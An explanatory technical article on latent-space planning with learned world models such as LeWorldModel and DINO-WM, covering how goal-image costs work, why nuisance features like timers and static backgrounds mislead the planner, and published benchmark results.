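# Goal images, goal sets and learned goal classifiers as objectives for latent-space planning

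## How a planner searches in a learned latent space

Latent-space planning is a method of choosing actions for a robot or a simulated agent. A neural network called the world model predicts the results of a sequence of actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare many sequences before the robot or agent acts. The predictions are embeddings, lists of numbers that represent camera images, and the latent space is the space of all such lists. The planner ranks the sequences using an objective. Many planners base this objective on a goal image, a single picture of the finished task, and give a sequence a better score when its predicted embedding is closer to the goal image's embedding.

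A goal image is convenient, but it can mislead the planner because the scene may look different from the image even when the robot has finished the task. For example, a clock may show a different time, or somebody may be standing in the background. Researchers have proposed four kinds of remedy, all of which modify the same basic planning method: training a better latent space, learning the distance, scoring only the features that matter to the task, and replacing the image with a classifier that recognises success.

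### Encoder, predictor and rollout

A world model of this kind has an encoder, which turns an observation, usually a camera frame, into an embedding, and a predictor, which computes the next embedding from the current one and an action. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example with about 15 million parameters, which one graphics card can train in a few hours. Its encoder reduces a frame of 224 by 224 pixels to 192 numbers. Its predictor is trained to match the embedding that the encoder computes from the next real frame. LeWorldModel is therefore a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model that learns to predict embeddings instead of pixels.

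Embeddings can be much larger than this. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, a vision network already pretrained on a very large image collection, as its encoder and trains only the predictor. DINOv2 returns a separate vector for each small patch of the frame. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares design choices across the JEPA family, and its smallest DINOv2 version has 256 patches per frame with 384 numbers each. That comes to about 98,000 numbers, roughly 500 times as many as in LeWorldModel.

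To look several steps ahead, the planner runs the predictor on its own output:

$$\hat z_1 = \mathrm{enc}(o_1), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t)$$

Here $o_1$ is the current frame, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and the hat marks a prediction. The whole chain, up to a horizon $H$, is called a rollout. It contains no images. Maes and colleagues trained a decoder that turns embeddings back into images, but only to inspect what the embeddings contain.

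Each predictor step in LeWorldModel covers five steps of the environment, because the model groups five consecutive actions into a block. In the Hugging Face configuration file for a robot-arm task, the predictor receives 25 action numbers per step, five for each action. On most tasks it also receives a history of up to three embeddings. A single frame does not reveal how fast anything is moving, and Terver and colleagues found that planning succeeded much more often with predictors trained on two frames of context than with those trained on one.

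### The latent goal cost

The planner passes the goal image $o_g$ through the same encoder and gets the goal embedding $z_g$. The latent goal cost is the squared distance between the last predicted embedding and this one:

$$C(\hat z_H) = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2 = \sum_{i} (\hat z_{H,i} - z_{g,i})^2, \qquad z_g = \mathrm{enc}(o_g)$$

The formula gives every coordinate of the embedding the same weight, whatever it encodes. It also scores only the end of the rollout, so a sequence that passes through the goal halfway and then drifts off is scored on where it stops. Terver and colleagues note that a cost could also use all the intermediate predictions. *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018), an earlier system in which a robot arm planned with predicted video, summed the cost over every predicted step.

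### One planning cycle

Finding the cheapest action sequence exactly is out of reach in general. Even in Push-T, a simple block-pushing task, a plan consists of 25 moves with two coordinates each, so the search runs over 50 numbers at once. LeWorldModel uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples action sequences, keeps the cheapest and resamples around them. With the published Push-T settings, one cycle runs like this:

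1. The encoder computes the embedding of the current frame and the embedding of the goal image.
2. CEM draws 300 candidate action sequences from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance one. Each candidate has five blocks of five actions, which makes 25 environment steps.
3. The predictor rolls out every candidate for five steps, which yields 300 final embeddings.
4. The planner computes the latent goal cost of each.
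5. CEM keeps the 30 cheapest sequences, calculates their mean and variance for every action in the sequence, and makes these the parameters of a new Gaussian.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat with the new Gaussian, for up to 30 rounds in all. The mean of the last Gaussian is the plan.

The first round is close to random guessing. Over later rounds, the Gaussian narrows around the region that has produced low costs, and the candidates become small variations on one plan. Thirty rounds of 300 candidates come to 9,000 rollouts and 45,000 predictor steps, and Maes and colleagues report that the full planning takes under a second. They use only 10 rounds on their other tasks.

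CEM is not guaranteed to find the best plan. It can settle in the wrong region, and it gets worse as the number of action coordinates grows. Since the predictor is differentiable, a planner could instead follow the gradient of the cost with respect to the actions. Zhou and colleagues tried this and found that CEM did better. Terver and colleagues found that gradient planners did very well on robot-arm tasks where moving straight towards the goal works, but got stuck in local minima on navigation tasks, where the agent may first have to go around a wall.

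CEM needs only one number per candidate from the objective. A learned distance or the output of a classifier can therefore replace the squared distance in step 4 without changing the other five steps, except that a classifier does not need the goal embedding in step 1.

### Replanning

A plan is only as good as the predictions behind it, and errors build up over a rollout because each prediction starts from the previous one. Terver and colleagues give a bound for the simplest case. Let $\delta$ be the largest error the predictor makes in one step from a true embedding, and let $\Lambda$ be the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. After $H$ steps the error is at most

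$$\delta\,\frac{\Lambda^H - 1}{\Lambda - 1}$$

or $H\delta$ when $\Lambda = 1$. Over a five-step plan this allows an error of $5\delta$ if the predictor magnifies nothing and $31\delta$ if it can double differences. The bound describes the worst case, and actual errors may be far smaller, but Terver and colleagues expect $\Lambda$ to exceed one in ordinary transformer predictors.

Model predictive control (MPC) is the usual protection. The agent executes the first part of the plan, observes the result, encodes the new frame and plans again. The number of steps executed before replanning varies widely. Visual Foresight replanned after every action. LeWorldModel executes all 25 steps of its plan, and its evaluation allows 50 environment steps, so the agent plans twice and can use the second plan to correct the first. Terver and colleagues replan only on Meta-World, a suite of robot-arm tasks,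 and elsewhere run a single plan to its end.

These differences make success rates hard to compare across papers. For example, galilai-group's documentation for its world-model library lists a success rate of about 86% for DINO-WM on Push-T with a fixed budget of 50 steps, and notes that the original evaluation had no such limit.

### What the person gives, what the planner compares, and how it scores

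The planner works in latent space, but the person who sets the task does not specify the goal there. DINO-WM takes the goal as an ordinary colour image, which its encoder then converts into a latent representation. The form of the goal, the space in which the planner compares predicted states with it, and the scoring rule are separate choices, and published planners combine them differently.

| Planner | What the person supplies | What the planner compares | Scoring rule |
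|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel baseline in Ebert and colleagues | A goal image | Predicted image and goal image | Pixel-wise error |
| Marked points in Ebert and colleagues | A point on an object and its destination | Positions within the image | Expected distance, summed over steps |
| Zhou and colleagues | A goal image | Grids of patch embeddings | Mean squared error at the last step |
| Maes and colleagues | A goal image | Single 192-number embeddings | Squared distance at the last step |
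| Terver and colleagues, with arm sensors | A goal image and a sensor reading | Embeddings of both | Image distance plus 0.1 times sensor distance |

One can change a single column without changing the others. Terver and colleagues changed only the scoring rule, comparing the sum of absolute differences (L1) with the Euclidean distance (L2) on the same embeddings, and L2 performed better in every setup.

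The middle column has changed most over the years. Visual Foresight predicted video frames, so the obvious objective was the pixel-wise difference between the predicted frame and the goal image. Ebert and colleagues report that this failed because the arm and its shadow cover far more pixels than a small object does, so the planner would move the arm to its place in the picture and ignore the object. They then had the person mark points instead, or give a few examples of success to train a classifier. Other researchers stopped using pixel space, some of them before this work. Terver and colleagues mention Embed to Control, a 2015 system that planned in a learned latent space, and PlaNet, which in 2019 ran CEM over latent rollouts but maximised a predicted reward. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel keep the goal image but compare it with the prediction in embedding space. One motive is to reduce computation,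 since Zhou and colleagues point out that predicting whole images takes a lot of it. The other is the hope that an embedding leaves out irrelevant detail, which depends entirely on what the encoder has learned because the objective doesn't enforce it.

### Reward-free training, and why a goal image appeals

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing at a particular task. PlaNet and several of its successors learn to predict rewards along with the dynamics, which ties the model to the tasks it has trained on. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM are reward-free, meaning they train on recordings of observations and actions with no rewards or stated goals.

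A reward-free model can be used for a new task without retraining. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model learned alongside one task's policy is accurate only in the situations that policy visits, so it needs retraining for each new task, even in the same environment. With a reward-free model and a goal image, the user takes a new picture, the encoder processes it once, and the planner starts searching. Nobody has to write a reward function or collect demonstrations of the new task. However, Terver and colleagues point out that there is no straightforward way to plan with such a model for a reward that accumulates over time, such as one for covering as much ground as possible, unless somebody trains a separate reward model.

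"Reward-free" means that the world model sees no rewards, but its recordings can still come from task-directed behavior. The Push-T recordings derive from expert demonstrations. For Meta-World, Terver and colleagues gathered data from agents that were being trained by reinforcement learning, then withheld the rewards from the world model. The recordings also have to cover the situations that later goals will require, because the predictor learns about them only from this data.

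### The test tasks

Five simulated environments recur in this literature.

In Push-T, the agent is a small disc on a flat surface that has to push a T-shaped block into a target position and orientation. It can only push, so a bad push may take several moves to undo. Terver and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if the disc also ends up in its target position. LeWorldModel was trained on 20,000 episodes averaging 196 steps.

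TwoRoom is a navigation task in which a dot starts at a random place in one of two rooms and has to reach a target in the other. The only way through is a door in the dividing wall, so moving straight toward the target is often wrong. The training data are 10,000 episodes in which a simple, noisy rule moves the dot toward the door and then toward the target. Wall, a similar task used in DINO-WM and by Terver and colleagues, has random trajectories as training data, and its goal may be in either room.

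OGBench-Cube is a three-dimensional task in which a robot arm has to pick up a cube and place it at a target location. Maes and colleagues use the version with one cube rather than several, with 10,000 episodes of 200 steps each.

In PointMaze, the agent moves a ball through a maze by applying forces to it. The ball has momentum, so a planner has to account for its speed as well as its position. Terver and colleagues train on 2,000 random trajectories and draw the start and the goal at random.

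Meta-World is a large collection of tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer, hammering or pressing a button. Terver and colleagues train on 12,600 episodes from 42 of the tasks and report planning results for two: moving the arm to a goal position, and doing the same with a wall in the way. These two tasks take at least 60 actions, longer than the plans described above, so the planner has to replan.

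The source of the goal image also differs. Maes and colleagues pick a random frame from a recorded episode as the start and use the frame 25 steps later as the goal, which ensures that the goal is reachable. For Meta-World, Terver and colleagues let a scripted expert perform the task for 100 steps, save the last frame as the goal image, and reset the simulator to the same starting arrangement before the planner begins. In both procedures, the goal image shows the scene in which the agent will act, with the same objects and the same camera. If a person photographs a finished task and wants the robot to repeat it on another day, the objects or the camera may be different.

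## Why one goal image can mislead the planner

In July 2026 a developer published an attempt to get LeWorldModel to play Super Mario. The planner worked from one goal image, and Mario could stand in the right place and still count as far from the goal because the timer showed a different number, he was in a different frame of his animation, or the enemies had moved.

The developer placed intermediate goal images along the level, mainly as a diagnostic, and Mario got farther with them. But choosing these checkpoints requires working out part of the route in advance, and the developer concluded that they did not fix the underlying problem with the representation. A linear probe, a small model that predicts one quantity from an embedding, recovered Mario's horizontal position well but not his vertical position. The embedding clearly contained some of the information that matters for finishing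 a level, although a probe that is accurate on average can still err by more than a task tolerates. The latent goal cost gave that information no special weight. In the developer's view, an ideal objective would cover a set of successful states or depend only on task-relevant features. That would mean adding a reward, a goal classifier or a learned value function, and the system would no longer be reward-free.

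This is one person's account of one game, but the mechanism follows from the formula for the latent goal cost. It also follows from the formula that some mismatches are harmless.

### Relevant and nuisance distance

Suppose that some coordinates of the embedding depend only on task-relevant features, such as Mario's position, and that the rest depend only on nuisance states, the visible things that make no difference to whether the task is done. Call the first group $r$ and the second $n$. The squared distance then splits into two parts:

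$$C = \underbrace{\lVert \hat r_H - r_g \rVert^2}_{\text{relevant}} + \underbrace{\lVert \hat n_H - n_g \rVert^2}_{\text{nuisance}}$$

Suppose the goal image shows Mario at the flag with no enemy in sight. Plan A gets him there, but an enemy follows him into view. Plan B leaves him two units short of the flag, on an almost empty stretch of ground.

| Plan | Where Mario ends up | Relevant part | Nuisance part | Cost |
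|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | At the flag | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | Two units short | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Plan B is cheaper, so the planner picks it and Mario stops short. Writing $R$ for the relevant part and $N$ for the nuisance part, the planner ranks A first only if

$$R_B - R_A > N_A - N_B$$

Here the left side is 4 and the right side is 8. The condition depends only on differences between the plans. If the nuisance part had been 9 for both plans, A's total would have been 9 and B's would have been 13, and the planner would have chosen correctly.

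### When a mismatch is harmless

The timer in a Mario level counts down at the same rate whatever buttons the player presses. All the candidates in one planning cycle have the same length, so they all end at the same timer reading. If the goal image shows a different reading, the timer adds the same constant $k$ to every candidate:

$$C(a) = \lVert \hat r_H(a) - r_g \rVert^2 + k$$

The constant doesn't affect which candidates the cross-entropy method keeps, because all candidates share it. It doesn't affect a gradient planner either, because the gradient of a constant is zero. The same is true after replanning, because all candidates in the new cycle share a new constant.

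So a state can be far from the goal image and the planner can still rank it correctly. By this argument, the timer should do the least harm of the three mismatches in the Mario project, because the other two, the animation frame and the enemies on screen, depend partly on what Mario does.

### What breaks the argument

The constant requires several conditions, and a real planner can violate any of them.

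The simplest case is nuisance that depends on the actions, which caused the failure in the worked example. A jump changes Mario's pose, and running ahead scrolls new enemies into view. The planner can even lower its cost by controlling the nuisance, for instance by choosing a plan that ends with Mario in the goal image's pose. The timer is also this kind of nuisance if plans can differ in length, because a longer plan ends at a later reading.

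An encoder that mixes features causes trouble even when the nuisance is the same under every plan. Suppose position moves the embedding along one direction of unit length, the timer moves it along another, and the two directions have an inner product of $c$. If $\Delta r$ and $\Delta n$ are the position and timer mismatches, the squared distance is

$$(\Delta r)^2 + (\Delta n)^2 + 2c\,\Delta r\,\Delta n$$

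With $c = 0$, the timer adds a constant to the cost, as before. With $c = 0.5$ and a timer mismatch of 4, a plan that puts Mario exactly at the flag has a cost of 16, while one that stops two units before it ($\Delta r = -2$) has a cost of 4 + 16 − 8 = 12. This is the lowest possible cost for that mismatch, so the planner favors stopping two units before the flag.

Real encoders are nonlinear. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how curved their latent spaces are by moving the state of simple games in a straight line and tracking the embedding. LeWorldModel's embedding travelled about 5 to 8.5 times the straight-line distance between its endpoints, depending on the game. When the path winds this much, the latent distance to the goal can rise while the agent is getting closer to the goal.

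Prediction errors are a further problem, because the cost uses the predicted timer rather than the real one. If the predictor misjudges the timer by $\varepsilon$ under some plan, the nuisance part becomes

$$(\Delta n + \varepsilon)^2 = (\Delta n)^2 + 2\,\Delta n\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$$

The middle term grows with the mismatch. With a mismatch of 3, errors of −0.5 and +0.5 under two different plans give nuisance parts of 6.25 and 12.25. This difference of 6 is larger than the difference of 4 between stopping two units short and reaching the flag, so the errors can reverse the ranking of the plans. With a matching timer, the same errors would each add 0.25 and leave the ranking unchanged. A large constant mismatch is therefore harmless only if the predictor gets it right or makes the same error under every plan.

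If the planner sums the distance over the same time steps for every plan, the timer adds the same total to each score and doesn't change the ranking. The timer can change the ranking if the planner scores each plan at its best moment. Suppose the timer matches the goal image at step 2 and is off by 3 at step 5. With squared distances, a plan that reaches the flag at step 5 scores 0 + 9 = 9, while a plan that passes two units from the flag at step 2 gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 4 + 0 = 4.

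A planner can also do badly because it scores the wrong time step, even when no nuisance is involved. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied LeWorldModel-style planners that replan after the first $K$ of $H$ planned steps. The usual score is computed at step $H$, which the agent never directly executes. Scoring at step $K$ instead repaired planning on Push-T and TwoRoom, and scoring over the steps of the plan also helped substantially.

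A success threshold can fail even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose a system stops, or moves on to its next intermediate goal image, when the cost falls below 6. If the timer adds 9 to every cost, the cost never falls below 6, and the agent keeps trying to improve on a finished task. Raising the threshold to 10 would fix this for one timer reading but would be too lenient for another.

Finally, the argument depends on squared distance. Cosine distance compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths, so a nuisance value shared by every plan can still change how the plans rank. Suppose the goal embedding is (2, 1), where the first number is position and the second is the timer, and every plan ends with the timer at 4. The correct plan ends at (2, 4), which has a cosine distance of 0.2 from the goal. A plan that overshoots to (8, 4) has a cosine distance of zero because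 it points in the same direction as the goal. Squared distance ranks the two correctly, giving 9 for the correct plan and 45 for the overshoot.

### Why the timer stays in the embedding

None of this would matter if the encoder simply left the timer out. Whether it does depends on the training objective.

Maes and colleagues train LeWorldModel on the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

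The first term is the prediction error. Alone, it would let the encoder give every frame the same embedding, which is perfectly predictable but useless. The second term, SIGReg, prevents this collapse. It projects a batch of embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and penalises the model when the values along a direction do not follow a bell curve. The embeddings must therefore spread out equally in every direction. Neither term specifies which differences between frames this spread should represent.

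A timer is a very good source of variation because its next value follows from its present value, so encoding it adds almost no prediction error, whereas encoding random flicker would add an error at every step. The regulariser penalises unequal spread across directions, so a coordinate that encodes the timer should vary about as much over the training data as one that encodes Mario's position, however few pixels the timer occupies.

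Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, make this precise. They prove that an ideally trained encoder keeps, among the sets of features that exactly fill its capacity, the one whose present values carry the most information about its own next values. Equivalently, it keeps the set $S$ with the smallest value of

$$H(Y_{t+1} \mid X_t) + I(X_t; Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t)$$

where $X_t$ is the whole current observation and $Y_t$ holds the current values of the features in $S$. The first term measures how uncertain the next values remain even to somebody who sees the whole observation. The second measures how much the rest of the observation would help in predicting them. A timer adds nothing to either term. Flicker that predicts nothing else adds all of its randomness to the first.

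As a first approximation, an encoder drops unpredictable details, but it may keep one that helps to predict others. Levy and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that changes at random. Its current colour helps to predict whether a cyclist will ride or stop, so if the encoder keeps the cyclist, the light may be worth keeping too. They tested this with collages of two photographs and a randomly changing light. At each step one photograph was replaced, and the experimenters varied how often the light determined which one. The more often it did, the more accurately a probe could read the light's colour from the embedding, even though the light's next colour remained random. The experiments used artificial images and embeddings of only three numbers, and Levy and colleagues say that they test the direction of the effect, not its size in large models.

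### When nuisance crowds out the task

Sobal, Jyothir and colleagues reported the preference for predictable detail in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), more than three years before LeWorldModel. They used videos of a dot moving around a square, with noise or overlaid photographs behind it. In some videos the background changed every frame, and in others it stayed the same for all 17 steps but differed between videos. They trained on a million sequences, then used a linear probe to look for the dot's position.

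The probe located the dot well when the background changed but failed when it was fixed, even after the researchers tuned the settings separately for each type and level of noise. Adding a second dot that never moved caused a similar drop in the probe's performance. A model that reconstructed the pixels worked with both kinds of background at all but the highest noise levels, although it needed tuning for strong changing noise.

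Sobal and colleagues explain the failure with a shortcut in which the encoder copies only the background noise into the embedding. The background doesn't change within a video, so the predictor can return its input unchanged and make no error. The background does differ between videos, so the embeddings spread out and satisfy the loss terms that prevent collapse. The total loss is zero, even though the embedding contains nothing about the dot. They suggest that a model trained on dashboard-camera videos might likewise learn the clouds, which are easy to predict, instead of the behaviour of other drivers, but their experiments used only the toy dataset.

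Their models prevented collapse by other methods than SIGReg, so LeWorldModel might have escaped the problem. It did not. Karmann and colleagues trained it on three simple games and then used powerful nonlinear probes to look for each feature. An error near 0 means that the probe could read the feature, and an error near 1 means that it did no better than guessing the average. For two of the games, the results with the default settings and with the best settings from a search were:

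| Game | Feature | Error, default settings | Error, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Score | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Pong | Bats | 1.002 | 0.018 |
| Pong | Ball | 0.999 | 0.163 |
| Side-scroller | Sky colour | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| Side-scroller | Hearts | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Side-scroller | Clouds | 0.248 | 0.059 |
| Side-scroller | Cactus to jump over | 0.769 | 0.990 |
| Side-scroller | Player's dinosaur | 0.983 | 0.751 |

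Tuning largely fixed the problem in Pong. In the side-scroller, the tuned model encoded the sky very well but the player hardly at all. Lack of space cannot be the whole explanation, because each game has only six or eight quantities to encode, not counting velocities, and the embedding has 192 numbers. Levy and colleagues cite a related finding in *The obsessed encoder* (Enigma Team, 2026) that a small fixed pattern could take up most of an embedding. A fixed pattern has endless fine detail, all of it perfectly predictable, so it can fill all the space available in the embedding.

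Training removed information that was there at the start. An encoder with random weights had an average error of 0.116 on Pong, compared with 0.658 for LeWorldModel with its default settings. In the side-scroller, the error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 in the first 5,000 training steps but was back at 1.0 by step 20,000. A developer who watched only the training loss would have missed this.

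Planning suffered as a result. Karmann and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in the four environments from LeWorldModel's own evaluation, which originally have no slow or static distractors, with a wood texture. The crop of wood differed between episodes but stayed fixed within each one. LeWorldModel's average success rate at 25 steps was 20.4%, and on Push-T it was 4%. With an extra training term that rewards the encoder for recording what changes between frames, the average was 81.8%.

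The goal image comes from the same episode, so its wood should match the wood in front of the agent and, by the constant-offset argument, add almost nothing to the cost. The low success rate must then come mainly from the relevant part. The encoder had filled the embedding with wood grain and recorded too little of the block or the arm for the planner to tell good plans from bad ones. Predictable nuisance can therefore do harm both by adding a mismatch to the cost and by displacing the features that should decide the ranking. A better-matched goal image helps only with the mismatch.

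*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports a case in which latent distance hardly reflects the movement of the object the agent controls. The agent has to move a red ball to a target without hitting a white ball that bounces around by itself. The researchers trained LeWorldModel on this task, then correlated the latent distance between pairs of frames with the distance each ball had moved. The correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and about zero for the red one.

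The red ball must avoid the white ball along the way, but the white ball's final position does not affect whether the red ball has arrived. The white ball also moves in the same way under every plan that avoids a collision, so at a fixed horizon it adds the same constant to the cost of each of these plans. Little else contributes to the cost, so the candidates have nearly equal costs, and small prediction errors are enough to determine which one the planner chooses. A nonlinear probe might still find the red ball in the embedding despite the zero correlation, but the latent goal cost uses only the distance, which does not reflect the ball that the agent controls.

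A world model for planning also receives the agent's action, which helps it predict whatever the action affects. Levy and colleagues infer from their theory that such a model should be more likely to embed features the agent controls than the same model without actions. They had not tested this with real actions. LeWorldModel receives actions, yet with default settings it lost the red ball and both of the bats that the agent controls in Pong. The inference may still be true, because it concerns only an improvement over the same model without actions, but any improvement was evidently too small to preserve these features.

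### When success hardly changes the embedding

The planner can also fail in a scene without clutter, when the only visible evidence of success is a small change, such as a light on a button or a symbol at the edge of a game's screen. Suppose the light adds 0.1 to the cost when it is off and should be on. Plan C moves the robot's arm into exactly the pose in the goal image but doesn't press the button, so its total cost is 0.1. Plan D presses the button but leaves the arm somewhere else, so its total cost is 4, all from the arm's position. The planner picks C, which closely matches the goal image but doesn't complete the task.

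Rarity is a more likely reason for an encoder to neglect such a light than its small area on the screen, since the Enigma Team's pattern was small too. According to Levy and colleagues, a feature is worth including if its present value helps predict the next values of the set, and a feature that hardly ever changes helps little. A light that is on in 1% of the training frames carries about 0.08 bits of information per frame, compared with one bit for a light that is on half the time. In recordings where nobody completes the task, the light carries no information, and the training objective gives the encoder no reason to represent it.

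A pretrained encoder avoids this problem because it did not learn from those recordings, but the light can still have too little effect on the cost. Suppose DINO-WM compares 256 image patches, and the light changes one of them by a squared distance of 1. If each of the other 255 differs from the goal image by 0.01, because of a shadow or a slightly different arm pose, together they add 2.55, so the planner can reduce the cost more by matching the shadows and arm pose than by switching on the light.

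## The view that a goal image is enough, given a good latent space

If an encoder keeps the wrong information, the direct fix is to build a better encoder and keep the goal image as it is. Yann LeCun and his collaborators at Meta and New York University have developed this idea the furthest. LeCun coauthored DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and the comparison by Terver and colleagues. In these papers, the view is more a working assumption of the planners than a thesis anyone defends at length.

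The argument is that a model that must predict every pixel uses capacity on texture and shadow that no task depends on, while a model that predicts embeddings can leave such detail out. If it does, two embeddings are close when the scenes agree in the things that matter, and plain distance can serve as the objective for any task whose result a camera can show. Zhou and colleagues add that earlier planners that learned from fixed recordings were less general because they needed extra help, such as expert demonstrations, marked keypoints or a dense reward, whereas a goal image requires only one picture from the user.

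There is some direct evidence that pixel detail hurts planning. Maes and colleagues trained a second version of LeWorldModel that also had to reconstruct the image, and its success rate on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%, though the lower figure varied a good deal between training runs. Zhou and colleagues also found that planning got worse when they used a reconstruction loss to help train the predictor.

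A JEPA is free to leave detail out, but the claim that it leaves out the irrelevant detail is harder to support. Maes and colleagues describe a JEPA as capturing the features most relevant to predicting future states, and a timer is highly relevant to that prediction even if it is irrelevant to the goal.

### LeCun's 2022 proposal allows more than a goal image

The programme goes back to LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which proposes the JEPA and an agent that plans with one. The agent has a perception module, a world model, a short-term memory, an actor that proposes actions, a cost module and a configurator. It plans by model predictive control, searching for actions whose predicted consequences have low cost.

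The cost module consists of an intrinsic cost, which the designer fixes and which plays the role that pain or hunger plays in an animal, and a trainable critic, which learns to predict the intrinsic cost that will follow from a state. The configurator adjusts the other modules, including the cost module, to the task, so it can give the agent a subgoal and later replace it with another.

In this scheme, the distance to a goal embedding is one cost among many. LeCun also discusses biasing a JEPA towards useful content by adding small output networks trained to predict quantities known to matter for a class of tasks. The view that a goal image is enough comes from the later planners rather than from the position paper. These planners kept the world model and the search but replaced the cost module with a single distance.

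### Three ways to build the latent space

DINO-WM uses the latent space of DINOv2, whose weights stay fixed while the predictor trains. Zhou and colleagues argue that perception is a general skill, which a model should learn from internet-scale data rather than from scratch in each new environment. Freezing the encoder also rules out collapse, because the encoder cannot change to make its outputs easier to predict. However, this also prevents the encoder from adapting to the task.

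V-JEPA 2-AC, introduced in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025), does the same with video. Its encoder learns by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of videos and is then frozen. A predictor that also receives actions (hence "AC", for action-conditioned) then learns from DROID, a collection of real robot arm recordings. For object manipulation, the user supplies a series of subgoal images instead of one final image.

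LeWorldModel trains its encoder and predictor together from pixels, using recordings of the environment in which it will plan. Only the SIGReg term prevents collapse. The closest predecessor, PLDM, is also a JEPA trained from pixels, but it needs seven loss terms with six weights to balance. LeWorldModel has one weight that matters, and Maes and colleagues report success rates above 80% on Push-T for any value between 0.01 and 0.2.

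An encoder trained from pixels can learn to fit the task's geometry. As LeWorldModel trained on Push-T, successive steps in its latent space pointed in increasingly similar directions, although the loss had no term encouraging this. Straighter paths make a plain distance to the goal more useful for planning, because every step along a straight path to the goal reduces that distance. This straightening does not happen everywhere, since Karmann and colleagues measured winding paths in simple games.

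### What the planners achieve

Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM on six kinds of task. They report success rates for four, each measured on 50 pairs of start and goal: a maze, the two-room Wall task, Push-T, and Reach, in which a two-joint arm has to match a target pose. The table compares DINO-WM with three world models from reinforcement learning (IRIS, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2) and with three variants that keep its method but change the frozen encoder. The variants use R3M (pretrained for robotics), a ResNet-18 trained to classify photographs, and a DINO network that summarises the frame in one vector.

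| World model | Maze | Wall | Reach | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 74% | 4% | 18% | 32% |
| DreamerV3 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| R3M encoder | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% |
| ResNet-18 encoder | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% |
| DINO, one vector per frame | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| DINO-WM (DINOv2 patches) | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |

The other two tasks are arranging a rope and gathering loose particles into a square. Zhou and colleagues tested only ten instances of each and scored them by Chamfer distance, which measures how far one set of points lies from another. DINO-WM got 0.41 on the rope and 0.26 on the particles. IRIS, the best of the three reinforcement-learning models, got 1.11 and 0.37.

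The comparison with the first three rows is weaker than it looks, because DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 normally learn from rewards and Zhou and colleagues trained them without any. They attribute TD-MPC2's zeros to the lack of rewards. The encoder rows are better evidence, since the planner and the cost stay the same and only the latent space changes. On Push-T, the success rate ranges from 20% to 90% depending on the encoder, far more variation than chance would explain with 50 trials (for a measured 90%, the true rate plausibly lies between about 79% and 96%).

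Zhou and colleagues think patches work better because a single vector loses the spatial detail that manipulation needs. But LeWorldModel, which uses a single vector of 192 numbers, reached 96% on Push-T, compared with 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM. These are averages over three training runs, each tested on the same 50 trajectories, so its lead over DINO-WM is only two trajectories per run. A single vector can evidently hold enough detail if the encoder has learned from the right recordings.

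In Maes and colleagues' chart of the other three tasks, the ranking changes from task to task. LeWorldModel beat both rivals on Reacher, their version of the two-joint arm task. DINO-WM did slightly better than LeWorldModel on OGBench-Cube, and both DINO-WM and PLDM did better than it on TwoRoom. PLDM may have been at a disadvantage throughout, because Maes and colleagues tuned its weights on Push-T and kept them for every environment, whereas its developers had tuned them separately for each. LeWorldModel's clearest advantage is that it plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

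LeWorldModel does poorly on TwoRoom, the simplest of the four environments. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg is the cause, because it pushes the latents to spread in all 192 directions when the scene contains little more than the position of a dot. But their linear probes give reason to doubt that the latent space lost information. The probes located the dot equally well in LeWorldModel and PLDM, with an error of 0.008 in both. The error was 0.488 in DINO-WM, which still planned better than LeWorldModel. They conclude that the predictor or the planning procedure may be responsible. A latent space from which position is easy to read therefore did not guarantee good planning with a plain distance as the objective.

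Changing the predictor can matter as much as changing the encoder. LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T was 96% with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and 78% without it. A smaller predictor gave 81% and a larger one 87%. The encoder and predictor train together, so some of this effect may come from changes in the encoder.

### Varying encoder, distance and planner

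In December 2025, Terver and colleagues tested which of these choices matter by starting from DINO-WM and changing one at a time. They then combined the best choices into a tuned model. Besides the usual simulated tasks, they tested on DROID and Robocasa. For DROID, they filmed 16 videos of a robot arm in their own laboratory. In Robocasa, a kitchen simulator, they tested the models trained on DROID without further training.

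| Task | DINO-WM | V-JEPA 2-AC | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 81.6% | – | 83.9% |
| Wall | 64.1% | – | 78.8% |
| Push-T | 66.0% | – | 70.2% |
| Meta-World, reach | 44.8% | – | 58.2% |
| Meta-World, reach past a wall | 35.1% | – | 41.6% |
| Robocasa, reach an object | 19.1% | 16.2% | 25.4% |
| Robocasa, place an object | 21.7% | 33.1% | 30.7% |
| DROID, action score | 39.4 | 42.9 | 48.2 |

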